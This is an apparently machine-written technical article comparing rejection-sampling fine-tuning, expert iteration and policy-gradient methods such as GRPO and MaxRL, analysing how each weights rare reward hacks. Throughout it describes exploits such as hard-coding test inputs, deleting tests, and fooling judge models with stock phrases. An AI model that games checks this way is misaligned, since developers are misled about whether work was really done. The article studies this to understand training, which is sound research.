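# Rejection Sampling and Expert Iteration: How Training on Filtered Successes Treats Rare Reward Hacks

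## Two ways to train a model on its own successful answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on its own successful answers. Developers have the model answer a large set of prompts, run an automatic check on the answers, discard those that fail, and fine-tune the model on those that pass. Repeating this cycle, sampling each time from the newest model, is usually called expert iteration. Developers use both methods late in training, after the model has learned to predict text in general. The main alternative at that stage is the policy gradient, a kind of reinforcement learning (RL) that adjusts the model after each small batch of scored answers.

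All of these methods depend on the check. A flawed check accepts some answers it should reject, and a model can earn reward by producing them, which is called reward hacking. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of a model's answers are reward hacks at the start of training. How training changes that fraction may depend on the method.

### Terms and an example

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and the developers check it with four test cases that the model can see. One kind of answer does the calendar arithmetic, including leap years. Another uses if-statements to match each test input and return the expected number, and it passes the tests too. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of lecture slides, gives this second approach as an example of reward hacking, along with deleting the tests.

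A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reward is the number the check assigns to an answer, here 1 if all four tests pass and 0 otherwise. A success is a sampled answer that the check accepts. An exploit is a success that earns its reward through a flaw in the check, as the if-statements do. All other successes, such as the calendar arithmetic, are honest. For a given prompt, a sample is an exploit with probability h and an honest success with probability l, so the success rate is p = h + l. If the model does the date task honestly in 30% of attempts and special-cases the tests in one attempt out of 2,000, then l = 0.3, h = 0.0005 and p = 0.3005.

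Training works with the logarithms of probabilities. A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, therefore has a probability below one in a billion. Its log-probability is about −21, which is easier to work with and is simply the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Almost any long answer, honest or not, is improbable as an exact string. An exploit is rare when h, the total probability of all answers of that kind, is small.

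### A policy-gradient step

A policy-gradient algorithm samples a few answers to each prompt from the current policy, and the check gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then computes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. It multiplies this gradient by the answer's advantage, usually the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward for the prompt, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It adds up the results, takes a small step, and soon samples again from the updated model.

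GRPO, a widely used version, uses the average reward of the answers to the same prompt as its baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, ran it on mathematics problems with 1,024 prompts per iteration and four answers to each. In practice, such algorithms take several steps on one batch before discarding it. They correct for the difference between the model that wrote the answers and the current model, and they clip the correction when that difference grows large.

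### Filtered fine-tuning and its named versions

Filtered fine-tuning is the general term for the sample-and-select methods, in which the check only decides which answers enter the training set. The model samples answers, the check scores them, and the developers keep the best and drop the failed ones. Supervised learning then raises the log-probability of the answers they kept. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same one developers use for ordinary instruction tuning on example answers.

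A developer can keep the top answer for each prompt or the top answers overall. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers to each, choosing the top answers overall keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another.

Filtered fine-tuning and standard reinforcement learning are closely related. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed in *STaR* that a policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline also ignores failures, so their filter approximates this kind of policy gradient. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) argued in *Beyond Human Data* that the key distinction is where the samples come from. Standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the model as it changes, whereas filtered fine-tuning draws a whole dataset from a frozen model before training on it.

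That separation is much of the method's appeal. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RAFT* that their method needs only one model in memory at a time, while PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm, typically needs four. The loss in performance can be small. In the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks before training, 49.9% after plain filtered fine-tuning and 53.9% after GRPO. Adding the policy-gradient correction and clipping to the filtered method raised its average to 52.5%.

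The name "expert iteration" comes from work on board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a neural network to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The network played against itself to produce positions, and a slow tree search (the "expert") found a strong move for each. A new network then learned to imitate those moves and guided the next round of search. The improvement comes from the search, and no step filters out failures. Researchers working on language models mostly replaced the search with sampling many answers and checking them. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, use "expert iteration" for the whole class of methods that fine-tune on high-reward answers. In their version, the model answers each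 question 96 times, and they discard wrong answers and duplicates.

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman and colleagues, has a model write out its reasoning before a final answer and keeps the reasoning if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and adds the result to the training set without the hint. The model gives only one unhinted answer per question, choosing the most likely token at each step. An exploit that would appear only under random sampling is therefore unlikely to enter the training set through unhinted answers.

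Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, worked on machine translation, where a learned reward model gives a score on a scale instead of a pass or a fail. A "Grow" step samples many translations and adds them to the original data. Several "Improve" steps follow, each fine-tuning on the translations above a higher threshold than the last, up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, simplifies this for mathematics and coding problems. With only two possible rewards a rising threshold changes nothing, so one filter does the job, and ReST-EM also leaves human-written answers out of the mix. (The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, the statistical procedure from which they derive it.)

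RAFT, from Dong and colleagues, samples a fixed number of answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because it only compares answers to the same prompt, every prompt contributes a training example, even if all its answers are poor.

This selection rule, called best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers can use it without any training, but each answer then takes n times the compute. Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that a single sample resembles the best of n. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) showed that one way of measuring this resemblance leads to supervised fine-tuning on the best answers, and another leads to a policy gradient. Their method combines the two.

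The versions also differ in which model they fine-tune in each round, and this can influence whether the effects of one round carry into the next. Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned the original model each time to avoid overfitting, and Singh and colleagues did the same to limit drift.

| Method | What enters the training set | Model each round starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex (Anthony and colleagues) | Moves found by tree search | A new network |
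| Expert iteration for mathematics (Havrilla and colleagues) | All distinct correct answers | The pre-trained model |
| STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | One correct answer per question, with a hint if needed | The pre-trained model |
| ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues) | Answers above a rising threshold, plus original data | The latest model |
| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | Sampled answers that pass | The base model |
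| RAFT (Dong and colleagues) | The top answer to each prompt | The latest model |
| BOND (Sessa and colleagues) | Best-of-n winners, alongside a policy-gradient term | The latest model |

Much of this literature uses the term "rejection sampling" loosely. In statistics, it means drawing from one distribution and accepting each draw with a probability set so that the accepted draws follow a second, target distribution. Keeping every answer that passes a pass-or-fail check fits this definition, because the target is the policy's distribution restricted to answers that pass. Many papers also use the term for best-of-n, which is a different procedure, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues remark in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

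### Where filtered fine-tuning sits in current training

Lambert describes the method as among the most widely used and least documented in its area, and says developers may apply it after instruction tuning or after reinforcement learning. Several technical reports from 2026 describe using it alongside reinforcement learning, in different roles.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world agents and uses rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four candidate answers to each query, and filtering leaves about a million examples. The developers then train the clean pre-training checkpoint on these examples and start the second stage from the resulting model. One of the filters is the same reward check that the first stage used, so an exploit that was once rare but became common during that stage would pass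 again.

*MintAct* (2026) uses filtering to merge models. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of four domains: mobile, desktop, web and visual tool use. The specialists then attempted tasks in their own domains, and the developers kept the roughly 90,000 runs that a judge model rated successful. One epoch of fine-tuning on these runs combined the specialists' skills in a single model. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) filters its instruction data after reinforcement learning. The trained model writes several answers to each item, and the developers drop the items it cannot get right, reasoning that these probably contain errors.

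*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) describes the method as standard for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. On coding tasks, the method discards every run whose final patch fails the tests, which is the check from the date example on a larger scale.

The successful runs can also come from a different model. For *Marathoner* (2026), the developers had Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, attempt 53,000 tasks, kept 40,820 successful runs, and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them for five epochs. The filter is the same, but this is not self-training. Whether an exploit gets into the data depends on how often the teacher produces it, and the student may never have produced it.

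### The worry about rare exploits

At the rates from the date function, 10,000 coding tasks with four answers each would produce about 12,000 honest successes and 20 exploits. All 12,020 would enter the training set, giving an exploit share (the fraction of selected examples that are exploits) of about 0.17%. The RAFT objective, as Xiong and colleagues wrote it in 2025, is a plain sum of the log-probabilities of the kept answers, with no term for how likely each answer was when the model produced it. Each exploit therefore counts as much as each honest solution, even though the model writes an exploit only once in 2,000 attempts.

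Fine-tuning may then train on that example several times. If the model becomes slightly more likely to special-case tests, the next round of sampling will produce more exploits, the check will accept those too, and what began as an accident could become a permanent habit. A policy-gradient run might also have sampled and rewarded the exploit, but it would have taken a few small steps on that batch and then drawn new samples, which most likely would not contain the exploit.

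People who devised the filtered methods tended to expect the reverse. Gulcehre and colleagues wrote that training on a fixed dataset is less prone to reward hacking than online reinforcement learning, and they reported that PPO quickly learned to exploit weaknesses in two automatic measures of translation quality. They also argued that a separate dataset makes reward hacking easier to diagnose, since someone can inspect the answers before the model trains on them. Dong and colleagues made a similar case for monitoring the selected samples. Rare exploits are hard to find this way. A reviewer who read 100 of the 12,020 programs at random would have only about a 15% chance of seeing any of the 20 exploits.

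## How much one success weighs in each kind of update

Like the RAFT objective, the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) gives every sampled success the same weight, so it does not discount an exploit for being rare. REINFORCE and filtered fine-tuning divide the result by different numbers, and the difference is largest on prompts where hardly any answer passes.

### The REINFORCE identity

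The policy gives the answer y to a certain prompt with probability π(y). The success rate p is the sum of π(y) over the answers that the check accepts. To raise p, an algorithm needs the gradient ∇p, which is the sum of ∇π(y) over the accepted answers. There are too many possible answers to add up, so the algorithm has to estimate this sum from samples.

A rule from calculus makes this possible. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, call this trivial equality the key to the derivation. Multiplying both sides by π(y) gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and therefore

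∇p = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), summed over the accepted answers.

A sum that weights each term by π(y) is an average over answers drawn from the policy. The algorithm can therefore draw N answers, add up the log-probability gradients of those that pass, and divide by N. The result equals ∇p on average, by the REINFORCE identity for a pass-or-fail reward.

Each success enters that estimate with a weight of 1/N. The weight does not include π(y), because sampling already accounts for it. An answer with a probability of 1 in 2,000 turns up about once in 2,000 draws, which keeps its average contribution small. When it does turn up, its gradient gets the same 1/N weight as that of any other success.

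REINFORCE even favors rare answers in one respect. Since ∇log π(y) is ∇π(y) divided by π(y), each update is inversely proportional to the answer's probability. Sutton and Barto's textbook explains why this is desirable, in a passage that Parr (2024) reproduces in *Policy Search* for a university course. Without the division, actions that the policy selects often would have an advantage because they receive more updates, and the policy might come to favor them over actions that earn more reward.

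The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a very simple policy. McGill University's *Policy-gradient methods*, another set of lecture slides, describes an algorithm that stores a numerical preference for each of a few actions and converts the preferences into probabilities. After trying an action, the algorithm changes that action's preference by the product of a step size, the reward minus a baseline, and one minus the action's probability. Suppose the date task from the previous section had only three actions: solve it honestly (probability 0.3), special-case the tests (0.0005) or fail. The last factor would be 0.7 for a sampled honest solution and 0.9995 for a sampled exploit, so the exploit's preference would change by about 1.4 times as much. The exploit would still be rare, since adding 0.1 to its preference would raise its probability only from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,810.

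These exact factors do not carry over to a language model, because its answers all share the same parameters, but a rare success does not get less weight there either. In *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues (2024) compared training methods by the coefficient each puts on an answer's gradient. They noted that filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples reinforces all correct answers with the same intensity. REINFORCE does the same when the reward is 1 or 0. A policy gradient therefore would not have given a rare exploit less weight than filtering does, contrary to the simplest form of the worry about filtering.

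### Dividing by samples or by successes

Suppose that K of the N answers to a prompt pass the check. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the K successes and divides by N. Filtered fine-tuning, in the version that Davis and Recht analyze, adds up the same K gradients but divides by K, because it discards the failures before averaging. If both methods start from the same model and the same samples, their first steps on this prompt point in the same direction, but the filtered fine-tuning step is N/K times as long.

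This factor is small when most answers pass and large when few do. With one sample per prompt it disappears, because neither method learns from a failed answer and both divide by one when the answer passes. STaR is roughly this case, leaving aside its hints, which fits the observation by Zelikman and colleagues that their filter approximates a policy gradient.

Davis and Recht showed that several popular algorithms each maximize the average, over prompts, of an increasing function of p, and that the choice of divisor determines which function. The function is p itself for REINFORCE, close to log p for filtered fine-tuning, and close to the arcsine of the square root of p for GRPO.

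The logarithm follows from the REINFORCE identity in two steps. Filtering leaves the policy's distribution restricted to accepted answers, so an accepted answer y appears among the survivors with probability π(y)/p. The average gradient of the survivors is therefore

Σ (π(y)/p) ∇log π(y) = (1/p) Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇p/p.

By the calculus rule above, ∇p/p equals ∇log p, so fine-tuning on the survivors multiplies each prompt's REINFORCE gradient by 1/p. This is exact if the developers keep sampling until they have a fixed number of successes. If they instead draw a fixed number of samples and skip prompts with no successes, the objective only approximates log p, and the approximation improves as the number of samples grows.

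For GRPO, the factor is 1/√(p(1−p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p). For small p this is about 1/√p, which lies between the other two factors. The table gives all three factors at three success rates, assuming many samples per prompt.

| Success rate on the prompt | REINFORCE | GRPO | Filtered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3005 (the date task) | 1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 64 | 1 | 8.1 | 64 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 45 | 2,000 |

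Since p = h + l, the factor multiplies the gradients of exploits and honest successes on the same prompt equally. But it does change how much each prompt counts relative to others. If the model never solved a harder version of the date task honestly but special-cased it once in 2,000 attempts, filtered fine-tuning with enough samples would give that prompt 2,000 times its REINFORCE weight. The ordinary date task would get only 3.3 times its REINFORCE weight. All of the harder prompt's extra weight would go to exploits, because only exploits pass.

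Davis and Recht note that the three objectives are equivalent when there is only one prompt, because raising p raises any increasing function of p. They also note that a model flexible enough to reach a 100% success rate on every prompt would maximize all three at once. The choice of function matters before that point, when improving on one prompt competes with improving on another, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the functions to p itself. Reaching the maximum would not rule out reward hacking, because a policy could also get all its answers accepted by exploiting the checks.

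### One success among 64 samples

A worked case shows how these factors arise in a single update. A model answers a prompt 64 times, and exactly one answer passes.

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of that answer by 1/64, or 0.016.

GRPO computes the average reward, 1/64, and the standard deviation, √63/64, which is about 0.12. The success has a reward of 1, so its advantage is (1 − 1/64) divided by the standard deviation, or about 7.9. Averaging over the 64 samples brings its weight to about 0.12, which equals the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a general result for pass-or-fail rewards. If K of the N samples for a prompt succeed, GRPO's update always equals the average gradient of the successes minus the average gradient of the failures, all multiplied by the standard deviation, √(K(N−K))/N.

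Filtered fine-tuning averages over only the successes. There is one success here, so it gets a weight of 1, which is 64 times its weight in REINFORCE and eight times its weight in GRPO.

If 32 of the 64 answers had passed, the differences would nearly disappear:

| Method | Weight of a lone success among 64 | Weight of each success when 32 of 64 pass |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| GRPO | 0.12 | 0.016 |
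| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 | 0.031 |

In GRPO, a lone success weighs about eight times as much as one of 32 successes, and in filtered fine-tuning it weighs 32 times as much. Only REINFORCE gives them equal weight. Although GRPO is a policy gradient method, it already gives more weight to successes on prompts where success is rare.

The lean toward rare successes comes entirely from dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average reward hardly matters here. Dr. GRPO, a variant that keeps the subtraction but drops the division, gives the lone success a weight of 63/4,096, or 0.015, almost the same as REINFORCE. Bay and Yearick also estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. The division raised the share of the gradient that falls on extremely hard or extremely easy problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Easy problems are included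 because GRPO's factor, unlike 1/p, rises again as p approaches 1.

### MaxRL and the number of samples

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) presents MaxRL, a policy-gradient algorithm based on dividing by the number of successes. MaxRL changes one line of a standard implementation, dividing the advantage by the average reward where GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards. With K successes in N samples, the average is K/N, so after averaging over the samples, the successes have a total weight of about 1 however few they are. In the 64-sample case, the lone success has an advantage of 63 and a final weight of 0.98. The weight is slightly below 1 because MaxRL, unlike filtered fine-tuning, subtracts a baseline, which also makes the failures less likely.

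The name refers to maximum likelihood, the standard principle of supervised learning, under which a model should make the correct outputs as probable as possible on a logarithmic scale. Tajwar and colleagues showed that ordinary reinforcement learning is a crude approximation to this. Their argument uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes. All k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k. The logarithm has the series expansion

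log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …],

in which every term is the probability that k samples all fail, divided by k. Taking gradients turns the failure probabilities into pass@k:

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Since pass@1 is p, REINFORCE uses only the first term of the series, and how much it leaves out depends on p. The gradient of pass@k is k(1−p)^(k−1) ∇p, so the k-th term of the series contributes (1−p)^(k−1) times ∇p. At a success rate of 0.3, the tenth term contributes only 0.04 times ∇p, and the first dozen terms make up nearly the whole sum. At a success rate of 1 in 2,000, the tenth term contributes 0.996 times ∇p, and thousands more terms follow before they become negligible. The first T terms sum to (1 − (1−p)^T)/p times ∇p, and this multiplier approaches 1/p as T grows.

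Tajwar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm averages over the successes among N samples, and skips the prompt if there are none, its average update exactly follows the first N terms of the series. Drawing more samples therefore changes what the algorithm optimizes, which is unusual. Suppose a success is so rare that even 2N samples would probably miss it. Doubling the samples from N to 2N roughly doubles the chance of finding it. REINFORCE then halves the weight of each success, so its average update stays the same and only the noise shrinks. An algorithm that divides by the number of successes still gives the lone success a weight of 1, so its average push towards that success doubles.

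For a success rate of 1 in 2,000, the average factor is about 4 with four samples per prompt, 63 with 64 samples and 800 with 1,024 samples, and it approaches 2,000 as the number of samples grows. In REINFORCE, the factor is always 1. How strongly filtered training favors rare successes therefore depends on the number of samples per prompt. That number ranges from four in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues to 96 in those of Havrilla and colleagues.

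Other work from 2026 confirms the shortfall at small budgets. *ANCORA* (2026) gives the average update as ∇log p times the probability of at least one success, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same limiting factor of 1/p for pass-or-fail rewards. In *SERA*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) treat the shortfall as a defect because it is largest on the prompts that the log objective is supposed to emphasize. Their method moves samples from easy prompts to hard ones while keeping the total fixed. They tested it on image classification, where the exact log gradient is available. With an average of 128 samples per image, the similarity between the sampled and exact gradients (1 is perfect alignment) rose from 0.43 to 0.63. With a flawed check, the same reallocation would put more samples on the prompts where the model rarely succeeds honestly, so sampling would turn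 up more of the rare exploits there.

### The range between and beyond

REINFORCE and MaxRL are two points on a continuous scale. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) defines a family of objectives that multiply each prompt's gradient by p^(−γ), where the developer chooses γ. Setting γ to 0 gives REINFORCE, and setting it to 1 gives MaxRL. GRPO does not belong to the family, but its factor is close to p^(−0.5) when success is rare.

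Zheng also derived the weight that each member gives to the average gradient of the successes for a given K. For one success among 64 samples, the weight is 0.016 at γ = 0, 0.14 at γ = 0.5 and 1 at γ = 1. At γ = 2 it is 32.5, so a lone success would move the model far more than a full set of 64 successes, whose weight is 1 at every γ. The weight rises with the number of successes when γ is below 1, stays constant at γ = 1, and falls when γ is above 1.

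A higher γ makes updates noisier. When K is 1, the average over successes includes only one answer, so everything peculiar to that answer goes into the update, and the variance grows with the square of the weight. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the prompts, how the developers measure progress and how much noise they can tolerate, and that there is no special reason to expect γ = 1 to be optimal. Zheng also points out that a larger γ lengthens the whole step, so a fair comparison has to adjust the learning rate. Comparing REINFORCE with filtered fine-tuning requires the same adjustment. Raising the learning rate of REINFORCE 64-fold would give the lone success the same weight as filtering does, but it would also multiply the weight of every success on every easy prompt by 64.

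### Normalization is separate from the choice of samples

MaxRL is on-policy, so it draws each batch from the current model and uses it for one update. It gives a rare success nearly as much weight as filtering does, even though it never builds a fixed dataset. Tajwar and colleagues measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model's gradients on individual mathematics problems during training and found that MaxRL, unlike GRPO, produced its largest gradients on problems with success rates near zero.

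The extra weight can help a lot when the check is sound. Tajwar and colleagues trained a small network to solve a million mazes, and MaxRL with four samples per maze outperformed RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with a baseline, with 128 samples per maze. When they trained language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. It also found at least one correct answer to a larger share of the training problems than GRPO did. The weight depends only on the rewards, so a rare exploit would receive the same extra weight as a rare correct solution.

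Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested when the weighting makes a difference. One rule they tried multiplies the on-policy REINFORCE gradient by 1/p, much like MaxRL. On arithmetic puzzles that the untrained model solved only 2.5% of the time, this rule reached about 80%, while GRPO and RLOO leveled off near 74%. For two models already fine-tuned to be competent at mathematics, which started at success rates of roughly 30 to 40%, the choice of rule made no notable difference. This is expected, because the factors diverge only where success is rare. *ANCORA* likewise reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the average and dividing by the standard deviation, though only in early runs that were not a controlled comparison.

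Heckel and colleagues also tested a direct counterpart of filtered fine-tuning on the arithmetic puzzles, which applied the same factor of 1/p to fresh samples but learned only from the successes. It did significantly worse than their rule, which also pushes the model away from its failures. The two kinds of training therefore differ in more than the divisor, even on identical samples, but the divisor is what sets the weight of a lone success.

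A filtered pipeline does not always favor rare successes. The factor 1/p arises only if every prompt with a success has the same total weight, for example because the developers keep one accepted answer to each. Many pipelines instead pool all the accepted answers and average over the whole set. If REINFORCE processed the 40,000 samples of the previous section's coding example in one batch, each success would have a weight of 1/40,000. In the pooled dataset of 12,020 successes, each has a weight of 1/12,020, which is 3.3 times as much. This increase is the same for every success, whether the answer is honest or a hack and whether the prompt is easy or hard, so its effect on the first step is the same as that of a higher learning rate.

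## Why policy gradients often pass over rare successes

Training on fresh samples can leave exploits rare, even though it reinforces a sampled exploit as strongly as a sampled honest solution to the same prompt. The model has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, and in the meantime more common successes keep gaining probability. PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how much one batch can raise the probability of any answer.

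### Exploits that never turn up

If an exploit has probability h and the algorithm samples N answers to the prompt, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − (1−h)^N, or about Nh when h is small. In the date task, where h is 1 in 2,000, 16 samples include an exploit 0.8% of the time and 64 samples 3.2% of the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) treats 1/N as a threshold, and an answer with a probability far below it gets almost no direct reinforcement.

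The other samples usually cause an update anyway. GRPO learns from a prompt only if some of the answers pass and others fail. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the probability that this happens while a given rare kind of success is missing from the samples. In the notation used here it is

(1−h)^N − l^N − (1−p)^N.

The first term is the probability of drawing no exploit. The other two remove the cases in which all the answers are honest successes or all of them fail, since neither produces an update. For the date task, the probability of an update from a group with no exploit is 75% with four samples, 99% with 16, 97% with 64 and 60% with 1,024. Small groups often contain only failures, and very large groups often contain the exploit, so updates that miss it are most likely at the group sizes developers commonly use.

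GRPO can also fail to reinforce an exploit that the model does produce. If every answer in the group passes, every advantage is zero. Filtered fine-tuning would still keep the exploit in its training data. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of the problems in Big-Math yield no GRPO gradient with eight samples each, and 17% yield none even with 64.

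However, the threshold of 1/N overstates the protection because it considers one prompt at a time. A model can special-case the tests in thousands of coding tasks, and reinforcing this on one task may make it more likely on the others. The chance of reinforcing it therefore depends on the number of samples in the whole batch. The training run in *DAPO* (2025), which describes a GRPO variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts per batch and 16 answers to each. If all 512 prompts were like the date task, the batch's 8,192 answers would include about four exploits.

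*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how rare an exploit must be for policy gradients to pass over it. The experiment used language models as judges, which sometimes accept a stock phrase such as "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers planted 14 families of such exploits in the starting model by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, with each family making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them. They then ran GRPO with 256 answers per step. A sample of 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one run generates, was enough to find every family that could take over. An exploit that occurs much less than once in 4,000 answers therefore seems unlikely to take over in a run of that length, at least when more common exploits compete with it.

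### How common successes pull ahead

The simple policy from the previous section, with a stored preference for each kind of answer, computes its probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the preferences and divides by the total. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is then just the difference between the two preferences. Each sampled success raises its own preference by ηA, where η is the step size and A is the advantage of a success. (The other terms in the gradient cancel, because GRPO's advantages for a prompt add up to zero.) Among N samples there are on average N·l honest successes and N·h exploits, so the expected change in the log-ratio of honest successes to exploits is

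ηAN(l − h).

The log-ratio drift that Lochab and colleagues derived is positive whenever honest successes are more common than exploits, and it grows as the gap widens. In the date task, the model produces honest solutions 600 times as often as exploits, so training reinforces honest solutions 600 times as often, by the same amount each time.

Lochab and colleagues treat A as a constant, but it shrinks as the success rate rises, which eventually slows the drift. The following figures assume that the date task again has only three actions and that training follows the average update exactly. By the time the honest solution reaches 50%, the exploit has risen slightly, from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,830, because both kinds of success gain some of the probability that failures lose. When the honest solution reaches 99%, the exploit has fallen to about 1 in 9,200, but it is still present, and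 the reward provides no incentive to remove it.

The drift is also only an average, so chance can affect individual runs. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that training concentrated on whichever output was most common at the start. When all three started out equally common, chance determined which one it concentrated on. An exploit that starts out 600 times less common would need a great deal of luck to become dominant.

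Language models show the same narrowing. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces a set of problems that each have several valid solutions, such as graph coloring, and programs that identify which solution the model found. Policy-gradient training reduced the variety of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons for a 3-billion-parameter model. Of the 128 Python problems, the number that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to as few as 22.

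Drawing more samples helped little. After training with 16 answers per prompt, two correct answers to the same problem differed only 0.4% of the time, and with 24 answers they differed 0.8% of the time. The rate rose to 37.6% when the researchers stored one example of each solution the model had found and kept training on these alongside fresh samples. They proved in a simplified model that a stored solution cannot be lost, because it no longer depends on the policy producing it again. D'Aliberti and colleagues note that rejection-sampling fine-tuning also revisits stored successes, and a stored exploit would be protected in the same way.

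Policy gradients can take much longer to learn the best answer when a slightly worse one starts out more likely. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, gave an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They used exact gradients, so sampling noise played no part. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. They then swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, and the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action.

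The policy gradient changes each action's preference in proportion to the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the bad start, the average reward is about 0.15, and the preference for the second-best action grows 4.4 times as fast as the preference for the best one. Soon the policy chooses the second-best action almost every time, and the average reward approaches 0.9. The best action's reward is then only 0.1 above the average, and the update multiplies that difference by the action's tiny probability.

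The policy still converges to the best action eventually. If that action were an exploit, its low starting probability would have delayed convergence without preventing it. How long this takes also depends on the algorithm. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs multi-step tasks in which the plain algorithm takes astronomically long, even with exact gradients and equal starting probabilities. Natural policy gradients, a related family that underlies PPO, do not have this problem.

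### What clipping adds

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual settings, a token in a successful answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%.

As an idealization, suppose that this limit applies to the exploit as a whole, and that every batch contains an exploit and multiplies the exploit's probability by 1.2. Raising that probability from 0.0001 to 0.5, a 5,000-fold increase, would take log 5,000 / log 1.2, or about 47 batches. Clipping alone would therefore not delay an exploit for long. The need to sample the exploit causes much more delay. If each batch contained 64 answers to a single prompt, the first exploit would take about 156 batches to appear. Reaching a probability of 0.5 would take nearly 1,000 batches, even if the exploit never lost probability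 between appearances.

Clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. In that project, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) adds that the ratios of low-probability tokens vary more, so a single limit clips different groups of tokens at different rates.

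*DAPO* raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% to encourage exploration and left the lower one unchanged. This increased the model's score on a mathematics competition from 36 to 38. In the idealized calculation, it would shorten the exploit's climb from 47 batches to 35.

In practice, clipping restrains whole answers much less than the idealization suggests, because the limit usually applies to each token separately. If ten tokens in an answer each become 20% more likely, the whole answer becomes 6.2 times as likely. Clipping also does nothing on the first step after sampling because, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, the old and new probabilities are then identical, so every ratio is one. Clipping therefore never affects an algorithm that takes only one step per batch.

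### Rare proofs in Lean

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tested whether GRPO reinforces rare successes. They trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model saw each of 9,600 theorems once and attempted 32 proofs of each. Training made the model better at finding a proof within 16 attempts but worse at finding one within 512.

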